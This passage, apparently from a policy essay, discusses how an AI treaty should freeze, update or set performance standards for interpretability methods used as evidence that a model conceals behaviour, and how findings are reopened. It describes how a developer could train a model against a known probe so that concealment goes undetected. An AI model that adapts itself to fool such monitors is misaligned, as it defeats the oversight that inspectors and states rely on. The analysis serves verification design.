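| Anti-Doping Code | WADA | Fairly high, but panels may look beyond the published limits | About a year for an ordinary revision, and faster for an urgent one | Moderate, because athletes may challenge a method but rarely have the data |
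| Chemical Weapons Convention | The secretariat prepares changes and member states approve them | High for equipment | Regular for reference data, slower where governments disagree | Low for an approved type, higher for the particular item |
| EU AI Act | Nobody formally, since the meaning follows research | Low | Potentially immediate | High, because companies and regulators can argue about what the phrase requires |

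The Kyoto Protocol could rule out challenges because an outdated factor for methane applied equally to every country, and all of them had agreed to it. Under anti-doping rules, a decision limit that is too low wrongly identifies a clean athlete as having doped. A false breach finding is closer to that mistake, so the anti-doping rules are probably the most useful of these models for interpretability.

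An approved method can also go uncorrected under those rules. WADA had twice checked its growth hormone limits against new samples without changing them. It commissioned the study of nearly 22,000 samples only after a panel that was free to question the limits had overturned a ban.

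## Writing a methods clause: freeze, update or set a performance standard

Treaty drafters can deal with changing methods in three main ways. They can name one version of a method, fixed in all its details, and keep it. They can let a technical body revise a list of approved methods. Or they can set a performance standard for how accurate a method must prove to be, without naming one.

Most AI treaty proposals from 2025 and 2026 favour letting someone update the rules. They deal mainly with limits on the computing power states use to train models, so a drafter has to adapt them to evidence from activations.

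### Freezing one version

A clause that freezes the method might read:

> Inspectors may use a reading of a model's activations to prove a breach only if they obtained it with the version of the method in Annex A. The parties may change Annex A only by amending this treaty. An amendment applies only to models deployed after it enters into force.

The best argument for this clause is that states know the test in advance and face the same one whatever year they are accused. None can complain that the inspectors picked a method after seeing what it would show. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument for numerical limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, saying that they head off disputes over how to interpret vaguer language. Their draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives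 an accused state only 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it, which leaves little time to argue about whether probes work.

If the parties freeze the method, they may freeze a mistake. A frozen method is also easier to evade, because a developer who knows it can build a copy of the inspectors' tool and train a model against it. In the two-neuron example, with weights of 0.6 and 0.8 and a pass mark of 4, a concealing transcript with activations of 5 and 2.5 scored 5. If the developer penalised the model for every score above 4, the same concealment might come to produce activations of 5 and 1, which score 3.8, and the probe would no longer flag it.

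Inspectors who fit a new probe to the finished model might catch the new pattern. But if the developer also knows the examples used to fit the probe, it can train against those too. The treaty could make the recipe public but let inspectors withhold some of the examples. The inspectors would deposit these with the tribunal under seal before they began. The state would see them at the hearing, so the inspectors would need new ones for the next case.

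A state bound by a bad annex would have few ways to withdraw. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change. Everybody expects interpretability methods to change, so a state probably could not use such a change as grounds for withdrawal.

### What a freeze can't hold still

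Even a strict freeze doesn't cover the part of the method that does the measuring, because the inspectors must train a new tool for each model. A linear probe needs one weight for each number it reads, so a probe fitted to a model with 4,096 numbers per layer can't run on a model with 5,120. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have the same limitation.

An old tool will still run on a later version of the same model, which is more dangerous because it may give wrong answers without warning. Suppose further training moves the concealment feature in the two-neuron model onto the first neuron alone. Five units of concealment now produce activations of 5 and 0, which the old probe scores as 3, so it misses the concealment. An explanation that holds at one checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) may therefore fail at the next. Barez and colleagues treat how features form, settle and drift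 during training as a research subject of its own.

The treaty can freeze the training examples and their labels, the type of tool, the rule for choosing a layer, and the controls. It can also freeze the pass mark if it states the mark as an error rate, such as "set the threshold so that the probe flags at most 0.1% of innocent transcripts". A fixed score, as in "flag every score above 0.7", may mean something different on every model. The rule for choosing a layer also has to be relative, such as "the layer halfway through", because models have different numbers of layers.

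The inspectors then have to fit the tool to the exact checkpoint in dispute. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would help them get that checkpoint. For training runs above a certain size, it would require a state to hand over checkpoints, including the final model, when the treaty's technical body asks.

A frozen recipe can still produce different tools from the same checkpoint. For example, changing only the random seed produces a different SAE. The annex should therefore also fix the seeds or require the inspectors to report results from several seeds.

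### Letting a technical body change the list

A clause for updating might read:

> The Technical Body shall keep a public list of approved method versions. It may add or revise a version after publishing its reasons and test results and giving the parties 60 days to comment. It may suspend a version at once if it finds a serious error. No party may block a change that affects a case against it.

Scher and colleagues favour this approach. Under their draft treaty, a technical body chooses the methods for reviewing models, and these "may be updated". In an emergency, its director can also immediately change some limits, such as the cap on computing power for training, but the change lapses after 30 days unless an Executive Council approves it. The council can revise the treaty's main text, and it holds a review conference every three years, though the researchers think this interval may be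 too long. The model reviews are meant to help decide whether the treaty's limits need to change, not to prove a breach, but a drafter could extend the same power to update methods to those used for evidence.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a proposal for building treaty controls into AI chips, puts more weight on consent. Under its proposal, an international body would follow the state of the art, but states would continuously renegotiate the thresholds. A country that can make its own chips could ignore a threshold it had not agreed to.

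*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) combines a freeze with an update. Limits on AI development would stay in place for a fixed period, and a new organisation, set up at the start of that period, would specify the conditions for relaxing them afterwards. The proposal addresses when to lift restrictions rather than how to prove a violation, but the same timetable could work for methods. However, even a two-year freeze would be long in this field.

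Updating lets the treaty keep pace with research, and a technical body can suspend a bad method without waiting for every party to ratify an amendment. But the parties may argue about who controls the body. Many of the specialists qualified to sit on it work for AI developers or do business with them. Lan and colleagues want interpretability researchers to write shared guidelines and keep revising them. They prefer an open process partly because they distrust standards from "potentially corruptible authorities". Finke writes that governments may weigh the risks differently from an expert council and see its judgement as a limit on their sovereignty.

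The problem could be serious under Scher and colleagues' draft, in which the Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. If inspectors accused one of them, that country could veto the method the inspectors planned to use. The council also decides by consensus whether a state broke the treaty, so a finding against either country would seem to need that country's agreement.

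The last sentence of the clause above is meant to prevent this, but the two countries that matter most might refuse to sign a treaty containing it. If drafters have to drop that sentence, they should at least keep the requirement to publish reasons and test results, so that a veto is visible.

### Setting a performance standard

A performance standard has to test both the recipe and the fitted tool:

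> A reading of a model's activations may count as proof of concealment only if the inspectors show, with 95% confidence, that
> (a) their recipe, applied afresh to each test model with planted concealment, detects the concealment in at least 90% of such models; and
> (b) the tool fitted to the accused state's model wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of that model's innocent transcripts.
> The inspectors must fix the recipe and the pass mark before they examine the disputed transcripts.

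These example figures show how much testing a standard requires. If the true false positive rate were 0.1%, the chance of no false flags in 3,000 innocent transcripts would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The inspectors would therefore need about 3,000 innocent transcripts with no false flags. With one false flag, they would need about 4,700.

For part (a), a recipe that detects concealment in exactly 90% of models also has about a 5% chance (0.9²⁹) of succeeding on 29 in a row. The inspectors need 29 test models with no misses, or 46 with one miss. Those models also have to differ in how they learned to conceal, because 29 models trained in the same way give little more evidence than one. AuditBench's 56 models, for example, share only 14 planted behaviours.

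Repeated attempts weaken the test. A probe with an actual false positive rate of 0.15% should fail part (b), and it has about a 1% chance of producing no false flags in 3,000 transcripts. But if the inspectors try 20 such probes with unrelated errors, the chance that at least one passes is about 20%. The clause should require them to disclose every attempt and use new transcripts after a failure.

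A performance standard is attractive for the same reason as measured error rates in general, which is that a method's age and reputation don't matter. But the standard depends on test models with ground truth, and those may not resemble a model that learned concealment by itself. Inspectors could then report a very precise error rate that doesn't apply to the model they are inspecting. Toolmakers would also have a reason to tune their methods to the test models. Finke expects something similar of conditions for relaxing limits on AI, because companies with money at stake would work to satisfy a condition whatever its purpose.

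Building the test models also takes time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a report on how states could check one another's compliance, says that verification tools need substantial time for testing, so work on them should begin early. If the parties wait until the treaty is in force to start building the test models, they will have a standard but no way to test methods against it.

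### One treaty from June 2024 to November 2026

Suppose the parties signed their treaty in June 2024, when SAEs were the most promising new method. The table shows what each clause would probably have produced as the research changed.

| Date | Frozen SAE version | List kept by a technical body | Performance standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024: signing | SAE readings can prove a breach | The same SAE version is on the list | No reading counts until someone builds the test models |
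| March 2025: Google DeepMind reports that SAEs did worse than linear probes | SAE readings still count, and probe readings don't | The body opens a review, and by September it has suspended SAE readings as proof | The SAE version has to show its error rates and probably fails |
| May 2026: Anthropic introduces natural-language autoencoders (NLAs) | No change | Some parties want NLAs on the list, and a cautious body allows them only as leads | NLAs fail, because too many of their statements are false |
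| November 2026: Goodfire and an Anthropic Fellows project argue for reading single neurons | No change | The body has to choose between the method's supporters and its critics | Neurons fail until someone shows that their labels can separate concealment from discretion |

The freeze does the most harm after March 2025. An accused state could show the tribunal evidence that a simpler method works better, but the annex would make that evidence irrelevant. However, the freeze would also have kept out the NLAs' unreliable sentences, because it delays the adoption of bad methods as well as their removal.

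With an updated list, the outcome depends on how cautious the body is. A body that approved SAEs in 2024 because leading laboratories were enthusiastic might approve neurons in 2026 for the same reason. The 60-day comment period would have helped here, since inneratom-ai corrected one of Goodfire's main figures 18 days after Goodfire published it.

Under the performance standard, inspectors could not have used activations as proof during these two and a half years. They could still have followed up leads, searched the training data and tested the model's behaviour. A state that fears hidden capabilities might consider that too little. But the other two clauses would have admitted SAE readings in 2024, when nobody knew how often they were wrong.

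The best choice is probably a performance standard with elements of the other two. The technical body would build the test models, replace them regularly and publish which recipes had passed. The inspectors would freeze one method version for each case before looking at the transcripts, so that the accused state could challenge a method that wouldn't change during the case. Capture would still be a danger, because whoever designs the test models has much influence over which methods pass. But states can inspect a set of test models and propose additions more easily than they can check an expert committee's general impression of a method.

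### Which version governs a case

Any clause that allows the method to change has to say which version applies to an old model. Suppose the technical body's list contained an SAE version until September 2025, a linear probe from October 2025, and the same probe with new controls for role-play from September 2026. A state deployed its model in July 2025, inspectors analysed the transcripts in January 2026, and the hearing is in December 2026.

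Applying the version in force at the time of the conduct would mean using the SAE again. The usual reason for choosing that date, that people should know the rules before they act, is a good reason to judge the state by the obligation as it stood in July 2025. But the state has a much weaker claim to know which method would be used to detect a breach, and by December 2026 neither side should want to rely on one that the technical body has suspended. If a treaty builds the method into the obligation, however, as Kyoto did with its factor for methane, the version in force at the time of the conduct has to govern.

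Applying the version of the list in force at the hearing would give the tribunal the latest science. But either side could gain by delaying until the list changed, and the inspectors might have to redo their work more than once.

The best starting point is the version in force when the analysis is done. The inspectors know what it requires when they set the pass mark, and the state can check whether they followed it. The tribunal should still consider later improvements that help the accused. If the role-play controls show that 70 of the 120 flags came from harmless fiction, it would be wrong to count those 70 just because the inspectors finished in January. Anti-doping rules make a similar allowance when a new limit favours the athlete.

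The inspectors may want to use the newer version as well. The court in Lallukka allowed newer limits on older blood, so there is no general objection to this. They should have to rerun it on all 10,000 transcripts and accept the whole result, though, instead of adding its new flags to their old ones. A clause could read:

> The applicable method version is the one in force when the inspectors analyse the evidence. The tribunal shall disregard a result if the Technical Body has since suspended that version, or if a later version gives a contradictory result that favours the accused party. The inspectors may repeat the whole analysis with the current version.

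### Reopening a finding

A method may also fail after the tribunal has ruled. International law has a standard rule for reopening judgments, Article 61 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states. The ICJ's *Application for Revision of the Judgment of 11 July 1996* (2003) sets out the conditions. A state must have discovered a decisive fact that neither it nor the court knew at the time of the judgment, and the state's ignorance must not be due to negligence. The state must apply within six months of the discovery and ten years of the judgment.

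The fact must also have existed when the court ruled. In that case, Yugoslavia asked the court to reconsider its jurisdiction over a genocide claim, citing its own admission to the United Nations in 2000. The court refused because the admission came four years after the judgment. Mujuzi (2025), in *The International Court of Justice's Jurisdiction to Review Its Judgments*, counts three applications that the court has decided under Article 61, all of which failed.

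Suppose the tribunal that relied on an SAE entry in July 2024 had the same rule. If the state argued that specialists had since lost confidence in SAEs, it would probably fail, because they changed their minds after the ruling. The state would have a better chance if it measured the original entry and showed that it flags, say, 2% of innocent transcripts. The entry would already have had that fault in July 2024, although nobody had measured it.

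The inspectors could reply that the state should have measured it at the time. When Tunisia asked the ICJ to revise a judgment about its sea boundary with Libya, it relied on the exact coordinates of a Libyan oil concession. The court held that Tunisia could have obtained them earlier. A state has access to its own model, so it could have tested the inspectors' entry before the hearing if they had disclosed it. The six-month deadline could also be a problem, because it passed in September 2025 if it ran from DeepMind's results in March 2025.

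The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 344* added Article 11.073, a rule for discredited science, to the state's code of criminal procedure. The article, in FindLaw's text as of January 2024, lets a convicted person apply for relief based on scientific evidence that reasonable diligence would not have uncovered by the time of the trial. In deciding what diligence would have uncovered, the judge must consider whether the field, an expert's own knowledge or the scientific method has changed since the trial.

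| | ICJ Statute, Article 61 | Texas, Article 11.073 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Either party | The convicted person |
| Does a change in the science count? | Probably not, unless it reveals a fact that already existed | Yes |
| How much must the new evidence matter? | It must be a decisive factor | With it, the person would probably not have been convicted |
| Deadline | Six months from discovery and ten years from judgment | None in the article itself |

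The Texas rule suits interpretability better because it treats a change in scientific knowledge as a possible reason to reconsider a conviction, not an automatic reason to overturn it. The applicant must show that the outcome would probably have been different, so a finding with enough other evidence behind it stands. The new evidence must also be admissible under the rules in force when the person applies, which stops an applicant from answering one unreliable method with another.

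A treaty needs its own clause to get this result. The ICJ won't revise a judgment just because both parties agree to it, as it held in the International Court of Justice's *Application for Revision of the Judgment of 11 September 1992* (2003). A separate treaty tribunal can have different rules. The Caribbean Community's treaty, for example, largely follows Article 61 but shortens the ten years to five, as CARICOM's *Article 219* shows. An AI treaty might say:

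> A party may ask the tribunal to reopen a finding against it if the Technical Body has suspended the method used, or if new evidence shows that the fitted tool was less accurate than the tribunal believed. The party must apply within one year of the suspension or of learning of the evidence. The tribunal shall order a new analysis where possible, and shall set the finding aside if it would probably not have found a breach without the discredited reading.

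This clause works only in the accused state's favour. If inspectors could reopen every case they had lost whenever a better detector appeared, no state would ever be cleared for good. They can still use the new detector to bring a fresh case about a model that remains in use. An exception for fraud seems fair. Mujuzi points out that the International Criminal Court may review a judgment if decisive evidence turns out to be false or forged. A treaty could let both sides reopen a case for that reason.

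The tribunal may set a finding aside too late. After a violation, Scher and colleagues' draft lets the council order extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which can include military strikes. The tribunal can end monitoring or sanctions if the method fails, but it can't undo a strike. A finding that depends heavily on a reading of activations should lead to reversible measures first.

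### What to keep for reanalysis

A right to reopen a finding is of little use if nobody can repeat the analysis. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency often responds to an ambiguous finding by re-establishing a nuclear facility's physical inventory, which is slow and expensive. Inspectors can do this because the material is usually still there, whereas an AI developer can delete a model in seconds.

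The most important thing to keep is the exact checkpoint that the inspectors examined. Recorded activations are also useful. Storing them for one layer, with 4,096 two-byte numbers per token, takes about 82 gigabytes for 10,000 transcripts of 1,000 tokens each, which fits on a laptop. But they only allow someone to apply a new probe to that layer. An expert who wants to try another layer, or to change a value and see whether the denials stop, has to run the model.

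The parties should also preserve the records that the inspectors disclosed before the hearing, the fitted tool with its random seeds, all the transcripts with the settings that produced them, and any test models used to measure the error rates.

Lan and colleagues suggest another useful record, a map of which claims depend on which experiments. If the technical body later suspended a method, the tribunal could see at once which of its conclusions relied on that method.

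A state won't want to hand a copy of its best model to foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues' draft forbids inspectors from taking data out of a training facility, so the copy might have to stay there under seal. Both sides could record its hash, a short code computed from the file that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the model. They would have to keep everything for as long as a state may apply to reopen the finding, and until any case then under way has ended.

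The treaty should also say that if the inspectors lose their tool and the remaining evidence isn't enough to support their finding, the finding is dropped. If the state deletes the sealed model, it should lose the right to complain that nobody can repeat the test.
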